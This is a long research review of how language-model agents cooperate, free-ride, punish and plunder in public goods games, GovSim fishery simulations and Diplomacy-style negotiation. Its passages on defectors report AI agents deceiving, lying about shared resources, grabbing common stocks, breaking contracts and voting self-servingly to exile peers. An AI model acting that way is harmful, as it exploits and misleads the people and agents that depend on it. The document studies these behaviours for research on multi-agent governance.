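Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns. The conventional models became more cooperative over time and then stayed that way. o1-mini left the sanctioning group and eventually gave nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort went back and forth between giving and withholding.

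That last pattern rests on very little evidence. Each of the other rows averages five runs, but the budget allowed only one run of o1-preview and one of o3-mini at high effort. Since the seven agents in a run react to one another, a single run of 105 choices is much closer to one observation than to 105.

### What it takes to deter one free rider

Suppose all seven agents have joined the sanctioning group and six of them contribute everything to the pot. If the seventh keeps its 20 tokens, it loses its share of what they would have earned in the pot, which is 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6 tokens, so it gains about 15.4. If each of its six peers then spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. The six peers have 120 sanctioning tokens between them and need to spend only six.

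Peers may still be unwilling to punish, because six tokens are only just enough to make free riding unprofitable. If only five peers spend a token each, the free rider loses 15 and still comes out 0.4 ahead. A peer whose token makes the difference gets back 4.6 in every later round in which the free rider contributes. One peer could buy all six tokens alone and recover what it spent after two such rounds, but it would do better if somebody else paid. Nobody can recover tokens spent in the fifteenth round.

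The gain from free riding and the number of peers who can punish it also change as agents move between groups. In a sanctioning group of three, a free rider gains only 9.3 tokens by withholding its contribution, but its only two peers must each spend two tokens to deter it.

### Where the free riders went

In the published averages, the reasoning models stayed out of the sanctioning group about as often as they gave 5 tokens or fewer, which is a clue to how they responded to this threat. In o1-preview's single run, agents stayed out in 55 of 105 choices and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 54. For o3-mini at high effort, both figures are 31. o1-mini stayed out 72% of the time and gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

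These were most likely the same choices, although averages can't prove it. If o1-preview gave nothing outside the sanctioning group, it must have given about 19.4 tokens on average inside it, which fits its large number of high contributions. The explanations o1-mini wrote alongside its choices also support this reading. In one of them, the reason for giving nothing is that the group without sanctions has no way to enforce cooperation.

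If this reading is right, these models contributed only where others could fine them, as a self-interested player would if it took punishment seriously. The averages can't rule out another explanation, that agents already inclined to give chose the sanctioning group. If the threat of fines did drive contributions, the weak point was membership, because an agent could escape punishment by not joining. In this game, an agent that stays out at least gets no share of the sanctioning group's pot. On a shared platform, an agent that rejected the rules might still benefit from the others' contributions.

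The same averages allow a rough estimate of how much punishing went on. Each token in a pot adds 0.6 to the agents' combined wealth. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another. A punishment destroys four tokens, one belonging to the punisher and three belonging to the target. If all payoffs followed these rules,

mean payoff = 40 + 0.6 × mean contribution − 4 × punishment tokens spent per agent

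The figures imply almost no punishment among GPT-4o agents, about one token per agent per round among Llama agents, nearly two among GPT-4o-mini agents, and about 2.6 among o3-mini agents at high effort. Punishment explains how Llama agents could give 5 tokens a round more than GPT-4o agents and still end up poorer.

GPT-4o-mini's punishments are harder to explain. None of its agents ever gave 5 tokens or fewer, and 83% of their contributions were 15 or more, so every member they punished was contributing something. Some of the punishments may have been mild penalties for giving less than the rest. It is also unclear whether o3-mini at high effort punished the right members. If its free riders were all outside the sanctioning group, nearly everyone inside was giving at least 15 tokens, and much of the heavy punishment there probably hit contributors.

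### Why agents reward, and whether rewards can deter

Every model in the experiment rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence. A simpler explanation for the conventional models is that their groups had no free riders to punish. People needed punishment to get free riders to contribute, and that punishment is counted in their punishment-to-reward ratio of 1.66. A low ratio in a group where everyone contributes is weak evidence of how the agents would treat a free rider.

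Rewards also cost the group little as a whole, because they don't destroy any payoffs. Some agents also seem to have feared retaliation. GPT-4o classified the reasons agents gave, and in the cooperative groups about 31% of the reasons for sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. This fear was largely misplaced, because the game reshuffles everyone's label each round.

Rewards can in principle deter free riding if free riders don't receive them. To offset the 15.4 gained by free riding, a contributor must receive at least 16 more reward tokens than a free rider. If all seven agents contribute, each must spend 16 of its 20 tokens on rewards every round, and gets 16 back. If the reported ratio counts tokens, Llama's agents each spent about 17 or 18 tokens on rewards every round, so their rewards could have been large enough to deter free riding, provided they would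 have withheld them from a free rider.

However, a group has to keep paying rewards for as long as they work, while a threat of punishment costs nothing once everybody obeys. This makes rewards vulnerable to second-order free riding. An agent that contributes to the pot and collects its 16 reward tokens but hands out none is 16 tokens better off, slightly more than it would gain by withholding its contribution. The group would then need a way to reward agents for giving rewards. Rewards work even less well against an aggressor, because paying a member not to attack gives it a reason to threaten another attack.

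The conventional models' cooperation may not have depended on deterrence of either kind. When the researchers weakened punishment so that each token spent on it removed 1 token instead of 3, Llama's agents gave 18.8 tokens instead of 18.7. When they tripled the price of punishing, the agents gave 18.5. These were single runs, but they suggest that the model gives by habit, like the steady contributors in the collective-risk game. Such a group can look well defended even if no agent has shown that it would act against a defector.

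### Do agents care about the price?

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests willingness to punish more directly, by making the agent an observer. One player divides 30 points between itself and another. The observer, who has 10 points, can accept the division or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The price varies from 0 to 9 points. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so punishing brings the observer no material benefit. The researchers compared 4,068 agents, running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,159 adults.

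The agents punished much more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The agents behaved as if they had a threshold. They tolerated a split of 15 to 15, punished readily at 16 to 14, and hardly punished more at 20 to 10. Price generally affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the price was higher.

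An agent that punishes no matter how many points it must give up helps collective security, because a defector can't count on escaping when punishment requires a larger sacrifice. But an agent willing to give up most of its points over a one-point deviation from an equal split would soon run out in a long game, just as groups that gave the same amount at 10% and 90% risk gave too much when the danger was small. A threshold also weakens the incentive to limit an offence if taking one point too many brings the same penalty as taking five. The game's design is partly responsible for this, since the only penalty it offered was the loss of everything.

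Liu and colleagues attribute the agents' severity to something like emotion. Before deciding, each agent rated the pleasantness and intensity of its reaction on scales from −100 to 100. Agents punished more when their ratings were more negative. They punished less when the researchers left out the rating step, so their severity was partly caused by the request for ratings. Adding one question to a prompt can therefore make an agent punish more, whether or not its answer reflects anything like a feeling.

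This behavior contrasts sharply with that of the reward-giving agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, even though o3-mini took part in both experiments. But the bystander in *Outraged AI* could only punish or do nothing; it could not reward anyone. It was also the only possible punisher, so it could not leave the job to somebody else. *Outraged AI* therefore shows that these models will pay to enforce a norm alone, but does not show whether they would do so as one of six possible punishers.

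### Punishing in public and in private

Groups can also reward punishers with trust. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o agents. An agent watches a player keep all $10 it was given instead of sharing it, and may pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decides how much of its own money to send to the watcher. That amount triples, and the watcher decides how much to return.

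When the watchers knew that the newcomer would learn of their decision, 64.8% of them punished, compared with 48.9% when they knew it would stay private. Cross and colleagues infer that concern for reputation explains the 16-percentage-point difference and that a more intrinsic motive explains the remaining punishment.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the agents. Each agent had a persona, a written background and set of personality traits, and without personas every agent punished. The difference between public and private punishment may therefore reflect how GPT-4o portrays different kinds of people more than its own tendencies.

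Punishing brought a small reputational benefit. Newcomers sent punishers 50% of their money and non-punishers 41%. If newcomers also had $10, a punisher received an extra 90 cents, which became $2.70 after tripling. A punisher that kept everything would therefore come out 70 cents ahead after the $2 punishment fee. But punishers returned 55% of what they received, which left them about $1.20 of the extra money, less than the fee. An operator that wants agents to punish offenders has reason to let other agents see who paid to punish, but the reputational benefit is unlikely to cover the fee.

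### Do agents punish the right members?

The clearest evidence on whether agents punish the right players comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026). It reproduces the four-player game of Herrmann and colleagues using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After each round, an agent can assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, who never learns who assigned it.

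| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final-round giving without punishment | Final-round giving with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that the agents punished generous members more. At 1.5 billion parameters, a member that gave 20 tokens instead of 10 could expect to receive about six more punishment points and so lose nearly 19 more tokens. Giving a token to the pot costs the giver 0.6 tokens after the return of 0.4. Antisocial punishment added another 1.9, which made contributing roughly four times as expensive.

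Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished mainly low contributors. Withholding one more token saved a member 0.6 tokens but brought an average of 0.25 more punishment points, which removed 0.75 tokens. Punishment was just strong enough, on average, to make giving worthwhile, yet contributions did not rise. The study finds more generally that these models choose a level of giving at the start and change it little in response to what the others do. Deterrence works only if potential offenders respond to the penalty, and this model apparently did not.

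Revenge does not explain the punishment of contributors. How much punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with how much it dealt out in the next. The study suggests that the models punish whoever stands out as the most generous, because the pattern appears in the first round, before any agent has been punished. This explanation fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters but not the one with 7 billion, which punished low contributors more in the first round and high contributors more overall.

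The agents may have punished more than the data show, because the software counted some replies with no readable number as zero punishment. The results also varied with wording. The study tried four names for the same sanction, and the name changed giving by as much as the sanction did. Agents with 14 billion parameters gave 10.7 tokens in the final round when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". Agents with 7 billion parameters gave 16.0 when the sanction was called a "fee", slightly more than with no sanction. The study attributes the fall in contributions to the economic cost of sanctions, but that cost was the same under all four names.

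Models this small are poor guides to what a frontier model would do, but the study shows that giving agents the power to punish can leave a group no better off, or worse off, than one without it. The danger grows if a defector can redirect punishment to an innocent member by accusing it.

### Judging an offence without a ledger

In all of these games, the prompt states exactly what a contribution earns and what a punishment removes. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong et al., 2025) tests agents without most of that information. Ten agents play villagers who fish a shared lake, and each must eat a fixed amount of fish every day to survive. They see one another's effort and accumulated payoffs, but are not told how effort translates into fish or how quickly the lake recovers. Each round, they propose rules in ordinary language and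 vote on which to adopt. Each agent may then punish one villager.

To punish correctly here, an agent must decide whether another villager has broken a rule such as one calling for reduced effort "for sustainable management". This is much closer to the task agents would face outside a laboratory. With a fast-growing stock of fish, groups of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. By the end, one DeepSeek-R1 group had adopted a rule limiting effort to a narrow range, with penalties for going outside it.

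The experiment doesn't show that punishment caused these results, because Gupta and colleagues never ran the language model villages without it. They switched punishment off only in a separate simulation with simple programs in place of language models, where cooperation faded sooner without it. Their list of settings also puts the amount deducted from an agent for punishing at zero, so the agents may not have had to give up anything to punish.

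The experiment varied whether agents could vote on a shared rule and whether they could see how others were faring. Groups with neither ability lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Groups that started with selfish instructions and could vote but not see how others were faring lasted 38. An agreed rule may matter even before anyone enforces it, because every member then knows what counts as an offence.

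### Does reasoning turn agents into free riders?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude from their comparison that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. Li and Shirado similarly found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) that models trained to reason free-rode more in public goods games. The reasons agents gave in *Corrupted by Reasoning* support this conclusion. When deciding how much to contribute, o1-mini's agents appealed to free riding in 28% of their explanations, compared with 0.1% in the cooperative groups.

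Yet the models in this comparison differ in more than reasoning. All the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* came from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company knows how else their training differed from GPT-4o's. The three versions of o3-mini offer a cleaner comparison, because only the amount of reasoning changes. Average giving rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At high effort the agents also became more divided, giving at least 15 tokens in 66% of choices and 5 or fewer in 30%. More reasoning seems to have moved them from middling amounts toward both extremes, although the high-effort result comes from a single run.

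The wording of the prompt matters as well. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a village project with "community members" and an "Accountable Group", o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69% to 46%, again in one run. Its agents joined the sanctioning group no more often than before. The payoffs were identical, so a purely calculating player would have ignored the story. Such a player also would not have given less when each contributed token returned more, but o1-mini's agents did. Their average contribution fell to only 1.4 tokens when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5.

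Cross and colleagues may provide the best evidence on how strategic thinking interacts with sanctions, because they varied the thinking while keeping the model the same. In another of their experiments, GPT-4o agents played a public goods game in groups of four. In one version, agents could send notes about a member to its future partners. In a second, they could also vote to exclude a member from the next round, and voting did not directly reduce the voter's payoff. Agents with personas and a prompt to consider other people's motives gave more in both versions than in the basic game, but they gave no more when they could exclude members than when they could only send notes.

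The researchers then made each agent ask itself which strategy would maximise its long-term earnings. Contributions now declined over time in the basic game, as they do among people, but rose over time in the game with exclusion. Considering their own interest therefore made agents less cooperative when the group relied on goodwill and more cooperative when it relied on deterrence, because they responded to the threat of exclusion.

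This fits the likely pattern among the o1 models, which gave nearly everything where they could be fined and nearly nothing elsewhere. It also fits the bystander game, where the two reasoning models responded to price more like people do. DeepSeek-R1's long survival on the lake is further evidence that a reasoning model can cooperate well under suitable rules.

In the Qwen study, models trained to follow instructions made higher opening contributions than the same models before that training, and no other setting had a larger effect on opening contributions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across 38 games and found a 48-fold range in how much they cooperated. A range that wide is hard to explain simply by whether a model reasons.

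Reasoning appears to make agents act more on the incentives they face, as modified by the goals their training and prompts give them. On balance, the evidence does not support the claim that reasoning by itself corrupts them. A group of such agents needs both sanctions that its members cannot avoid and members who are willing to pay for them. Contracts or deposits that penalise an offender automatically would remove the need for members willing to pay.

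### What newer models do

In experiments, more recent models cooperate readily with generous partners and much less with exploitative ones, at least one to one. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all with reasoning. Their average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones.

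Refusing to cooperate with an exploiter is an easy form of punishment, because the punisher saves money by doing it. In a larger group it is also indiscriminate. In the seven-member game, an agent that responds to one free rider by withholding its own 20 tokens takes 4.6 tokens from every other member, including the five that did nothing wrong, and those five may withhold in turn. Costly, targeted punishment is meant to avoid that spiral, but a high score against a single extortionist does not show that a model would pay for it.

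Groups of current models also differ from groups of people in ways that the models' own predictions do not show. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 classic experiments on human behaviour, using agents that take actions such as contributing, voting and imposing penalties. They asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, to predict whether a change in the rules would raise or lower an outcome. They then ran the experiments with groups of agents based on the same models.

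The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the direction of the effect found in people 92% of the time. Its agents reproduced that direction in 66% of simulations and produced the opposite effect in 21%, compared with 59% and 29% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model may therefore correctly predict that punishment makes people contribute more, while a group of its copies responds to punishment differently. Similarly, agents in the collective-risk game described the effect of risk correctly but then did not act on it.

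The agents' behavior also depends on how their instructions are worded. Zheng and colleagues reworded the instruction that sets up the agents' roles, keeping its meaning roughly the same. GLM-5.3's agents reproduced the direction of the human result in 54% of simulations with the worst wording and 74% with the best. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added one-sentence rules of conduct to agents' instructions in a public goods game and tested them in 268 combinations of model and wording. Some rules had consistent effects. But different ways of telling agents to dislike inequality could move the outcome in opposite directions, and moving a sentence to another place in the instructions could change its effect. An operator that relies on agents to police one another would have to test their exact instructions, and retest them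 after every edit.

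## Can a group stop one member that plunders a shared resource?

A free rider can harm the others only by withholding its own contribution. An aggressor may be able to do more harm than that if the group depends on a common-pool resource, a shared stock such as a fishery that regrows but can run out if overused. One member can take so much that nothing grows back, and it can do so before the others agree on a response.

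### The lake

Most experiments on this problem use a version of GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk freely in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months.

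Because the fish double, the group can take half the stock each month without reducing the next month's stock. When the lake is full, half is 50 tons, or 10 tons per member.

In 2024, most models failed to sustain a shared resource even without a defector. The best of the fifteen tested, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53% of runs across the lake scenario and two equivalent ones, and many models ruined it in the first month. Newer models do much better. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), groups of four GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents lasted all 12 months every time. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size, which is more evidence against the idea that reasoning by itself harms cooperation.

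Piatti and colleagues also added a greedy newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The four had three months to settle into a routine before the fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent nearly halved. The four could sanction the newcomer only by talking to it. In one of the better runs, it took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after they talked to it.

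### One greedy boat

Suppose four members always take a fair share, which is one tenth of the current stock for each member, rounded down to whole tons. The fifth takes 25 tons whenever it can.

| Month | Stock at start | Four restrained members take | Greedy member takes | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 28 | 25 | 17 | 34 |
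| 3 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy member finishes with 72 tons and each of the others with 20. If all five had taken 10 tons a month for a year, each would have had 120. Plunder is therefore a poor plan even for a selfish agent, unless it expects to leave early, fails to look ahead or wants to do harm. Taking a smaller excess also empties the lake, but more slowly. A member that takes 15 tons a month, 5 more than its share when the lake is full, empties it in the seventh month.

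The other four could save the lake by cutting their catches to 6 tons a month each from the first month, which lets it refill every time. But the greedy member then catches 300 tons over the year while each of the others catches 72, so their restraint turns a ruinous plan into a very profitable one. Restraint also fails if the greedy member takes more than 50 tons a month, because the stock then shrinks even when nobody else fishes.

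### Better-planned defectors

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including greed. A member may also promise restraint without meaning it, threaten the others, grab a large share early so that latecomers must accept what is left, or overfish out of panic that others are about to. It may also punish rule-breakers, even when this also harms itself. For each kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several month-by-month plans, discarded those that broke the rules, picked the most effective and revised it as the game went on. One agent in a group of four followed the plan.

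| Model | Months survived, all members cooperative | Months survived with one uncooperative member |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column averages over all six behaviours. Greed and early grabbing destroyed the stock fastest, and deception took longer. More thorough planning made the defector much more damaging. A combined score for the group's survival, catch and equality fell to 51% of its cooperative level when the defector followed a single unfiltered plan, and to 16% when it used the full procedure. Experiments that only tell an agent to be greedy, as the newcomer test did, may understate the damage a competent defector could do.

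The punishing agents did the least damage because they acted only after another member had overfished, but one of their plans set a penalty that never ended. For six months the agent warns that it will take 40 tons every month if anyone takes more than 8. In the seventh month another member takes 15, and the agent takes 40 in every remaining month. With four members, a fair share of a full lake is 12.5 tons, so the other member exceeded it by 2.5 tons. Taking 40 tons a month in response would empty a full lake in two months, even if the other three members kept to their fair shares.

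### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares several ways of stopping a plunderer in the same kind of fishery. With no enforcement, a single adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, drove the stock to zero within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not prevent this. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the lake improved outcomes by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs using different random seeds. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

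Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. *Restitution Over Deterrence* concludes from the contrast with the other models that formal enforcement works because it does not depend on "social responsiveness". Persuasion requires members that confront the offender and, presumably, an offender that can be persuaded, whereas a vote can return the fish without changing the offender's mind.

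Why restitution should beat ejection is a matter of inference, but GovSim's arithmetic suggests one reason. Ejection prevents the next raid and leaves the damage from the last one. Here is the lake one month after a first raid, if the other four members took 10 tons each:

| Size of the first raid | Next month's stock if the catch goes back at once | Next month's stock if the group ejects the raider |
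|---|---|---|
| 25 tons | 100 | 70 |
| 55 tons | 100 | 10 |
| 60 tons | 100 | 0 |

Ejection is a good remedy after a raid of 25 tons, since the remaining four members can refill the lake by taking 5 tons each for a month. After a raid of 55 tons, they must stop fishing for four months to refill it, and a raid of 60 leaves them no stock to protect. Successful persuasion leaves the same stock as ejection, but with a fifth boat still fishing. Delayed restitution has a similar weakness, because fish missing from the lake at the end of the month do not breed, and fish returned after a collapse are of no use. A stock that disappears in two or three rounds suggests large early raids, when these differences matter most.

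Another possible reason is that agents are reluctant to throw a member out. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote binding laws for a GovSim lake as short computer programs. Before each vote, they saw a preview of what the law would do. Laws whose preview named a member for exile made up 17% of proposals, the second most common kind, but only 1.6% of them passed. Rehm then put one exile law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member to be exiled and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in some later crisis.

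The exiled members in that experiment had done nothing wrong. The lake could not feed five, and exile reduced the number it had to feed. Agents may be more willing to expel a plunderer, but voting to return one month's catch is a much smaller step for them, and a mistaken vote is easier to correct.

Restitution also works differently from deterrence. The vote deters a raider that compares a catch of 25 tons with its fair share of 10 only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time, because only then does the raider expect to keep less than 10 tons. An offender that ignores incentives will raid anyway. Restitution protects the lake from both kinds of raider, provided that the votes keep succeeding. In the example with a 25-ton raider, the lake can recover from two failed votes in a row but not from three.

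A member that votes for restitution also gives up nothing and gets a fuller lake. This largely removes second-order free riding, but success here therefore does not show that agents would punish a plunderer if they had to give something up to do so. The penalty ends once the fish are back, so members do not have to decide when to stop punishing.

### What the vote depends on

A vote can return the right catch only if the members know who took too much. In GovSim they do, because every catch is public. In the model behind the fishing villages of Gupta and colleagues, each member can inspect only one randomly chosen peer per round. If everyone in a group of five does so, the probability that nobody inspects the plunderer is 32%, and the probability that at least three members do is only 5%. A majority vote would therefore nearly always require some members to rely on others' reports, and a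 defector could make false ones.

The members must also be willing to convict. Rehm found that agents judge a law partly by whom it penalizes. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own exile proposals 85% of the time when they turned out to remove a peer and 3% of the time when they turned out to remove Qwen itself. A plunderer will presumably vote to keep its fish, so there is reason not to count its vote, just as the League Covenant did not count the votes of parties to a dispute.

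Procedure also affected how these agents voted. Support for removing a peer fell by 28 percentage points when a note told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 when a note told them the removed agent would not survive. The larger drop seems reasonable, since the proposed law met none of the three requirements. It might help an operator who wants agents to convict a real plunderer to supply the evidence and the warning with the ballot, although Rehm did not test a case in which the requirements were met.

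Groups left to themselves may never set up such a vote. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents wrote by discussion with rules that an outside program evolved for them. In a public goods game, the program evolved an instruction to spend a token punishing anyone who gave too little. One of the discussing groups instead adopted a minimum contribution, with any shortfall "automatically" deducted. The simulation had no way to make that deduction, so the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to comply. People have trouble designing sanctions too. *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), a conference paper, suggests that inexperienced human groups may need guidance on restorative justice, and some experience of abusive enforcement, before they design wise sanctions.

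Someone has to be in charge of the mechanism that moves the fish. On a real platform, that might mean revoking access to computing time or reversing a payment, but some resources can't be returned once used. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that safety research should evaluate groups of agents as governed systems, and lists failures of repair among the possible problems.

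### When the plunderer cannot be outvoted

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests a group without any such mechanism. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to its limit. In one version, a "boss" moves last but can take no more than $30, the same as everyone else. In another, a "king" moves last and can take everything that remains. The prompts do not encourage greed, and the other three agents can neither talk nor impose sanctions.

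GPT-5 groups survived all 12 rounds in every run when the members were equal or when one was a boss. With a king, none survived, and the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o's king showed enough restraint to preserve the pool in every run. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 35% with a boss and 73% with a king. An agent can therefore plunder the pool without being told to, because nothing stops it.

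In a third version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. In a separate test, o4-mini correctly identified every such announcement as true or false. Its pools still collapsed after 1.2 rounds on average, because members had no way to act against the king even if they recognised a lie.

The difference between boss and king also suggests that a group can protect a resource without a vote by limiting how much any member can take at once. In the fishery of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the stock starts at 3,000 fish and an agent can catch at most 100 per round, so a lone plunderer can take at most half the starting stock over the 15 rounds, even if no fish breed. A limit this tight gives the others time to respond, but it can also prevent legitimate heavy use, and it does little against a group of plunderers.

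### Electing a leader

A group might instead elect a leader. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to a GovSim-type simulation. In each of up to six rounds, four of the eight agents in a group ran for leader. The candidates' prompts gave them attitudes ranging from altruistic to "competitive" (eager to earn more than the others). The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch. Groups with elected leaders survived 129% longer and caught 55% more in total than groups with no leader.

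Part of that gain may come from the makeup of the groups, because the leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, whereas most groups with elections included altruistic or group-minded candidates that fished lightly. Groups with one permanent leader make a cleaner comparison. With GPT-4o agents prompted to be truthful, the resource lasted 5.8 rounds under a permanent leader who cared about the group and 1.1 rounds under a competitive one, who took about 35 units a round. It lasted 4.5 rounds under elected leaders, so elections are less effective than a reliably good leader but protect the group from being stuck with a bad one.

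Voters rarely chose competitive candidates, who often received no votes. Losing denied them authority but did not make them fish less. In the mixed GPT-4o groups, the competitive candidate still took about 11 units a round, although an equal share of the sustainable catch was about 6.

### More than one plunderer

A second raider speeds up the collapse. If two of the five members take 25 tons each, the full lake falls to 40 tons after one month and is empty after two.

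Faulkner and colleagues varied how many candidates were self-interested. With GPT-4o agents whose prompts allowed lying, the resource lasted 4.6 rounds when two of the four candidates were self-interested and 1.8 when three were. With truthful prompts, it lasted 3.9 rounds in either case. Groups of 20 truthful GPT-4.1 agents survived all six rounds, even with three self-interested candidates. Extra self-interested members seem to do the most harm when they can also mislead the others.

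Agents that overfish through poor judgement are a milder problem. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, mixed a strong cooperator, DeepSeek-V3, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in ratios of four to one and two to three. They found that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. The weaker agents had no instructions to defect, so the result provides little evidence about members that overfish on purpose.

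Voting becomes less effective against deliberate plunderers as they gain seats. Suppose a group of five decides by majority, and each honest member independently votes correctly nine times in ten. Suppose also that plunderers always vote to protect themselves and one another. With one plunderer, at least three of the four honest members must vote correctly to convict, which happens 95% of the time. With two, all three honest members must vote correctly, and the conviction rate falls to 73%. With three, the plunderers control the vote and can confiscate the honest members' fish.

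Barring two accused plunderers from voting would raise the conviction rate to 97%, because votes from two of the three remaining members would be enough to convict. But if members lose their vote just for being accused, plunderers have a strong incentive to accuse others first.

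## Do agents in Diplomacy-style games punish those who break promises?

The plunderers in the fishing experiments took too much in full view of the group. To study members that break private promises, researchers have mainly used Diplomacy, a board game in which players need allies to make progress and may betray them at any time.

### Seven powers and no referee

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 provinces called supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) explains that players negotiate privately in pairs and that their agreements are not binding. All players then reveal their orders simultaneously.

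Alliances matter in Diplomacy because units are equally strong. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds alone, but red gets in if another unit in Picardy spends its turn supporting it. That unit may belong to a different player, who can promise support and then order something else. The ally finds out only when it is too late to change its own orders.

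Punishing a traitor uses units that could be capturing supply centres. Other players have little reason to help, and they may not know that a promise was broken, because they can see an attack on the board but not whether the attacker had promised not to make it.

### Agents built to punish

The closest precedent for testing collective punishment in this game is *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a DeepMind study by Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022). Its agents were neural networks that learned to play by imitating people and then improved through trial and error. They were not language models, and they negotiated by exchanging formal contracts instead of sentences.

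A contract covers two players for one turn and limits the moves each may make. In one version of the experiment, the only contract is a peace agreement, under which neither player may move into the other's provinces or supply centres or help anyone else do so. It takes effect if both players propose it. In another version, each player can offer every other player a contract that fixes all the moves both will make. Each player then chooses one contract, which takes effect only if the other party chooses it too.

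Agents judge a contract by simulating what would probably happen next turn with and without it. Among contracts that fix every move, they favor those with a larger product of the two players' gains in their chance of winning. A deal that adds 3 percentage points for each player (a product of 9) therefore beats one that adds 5 points for one player and 1 for the other (a product of 5). When the software enforced all contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not.

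Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts unenforceable and added deviators. A simple deviator signs contracts and ignores them. A conditional deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract and chooses its own best move on that assumption. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

The researchers tried two defences. In the milder one, an agent that suffers a breach refuses all further communication with the offender for the rest of the game. In the harsher one, it also tries to make the offender lose, by choosing the move with the highest value of

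own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning

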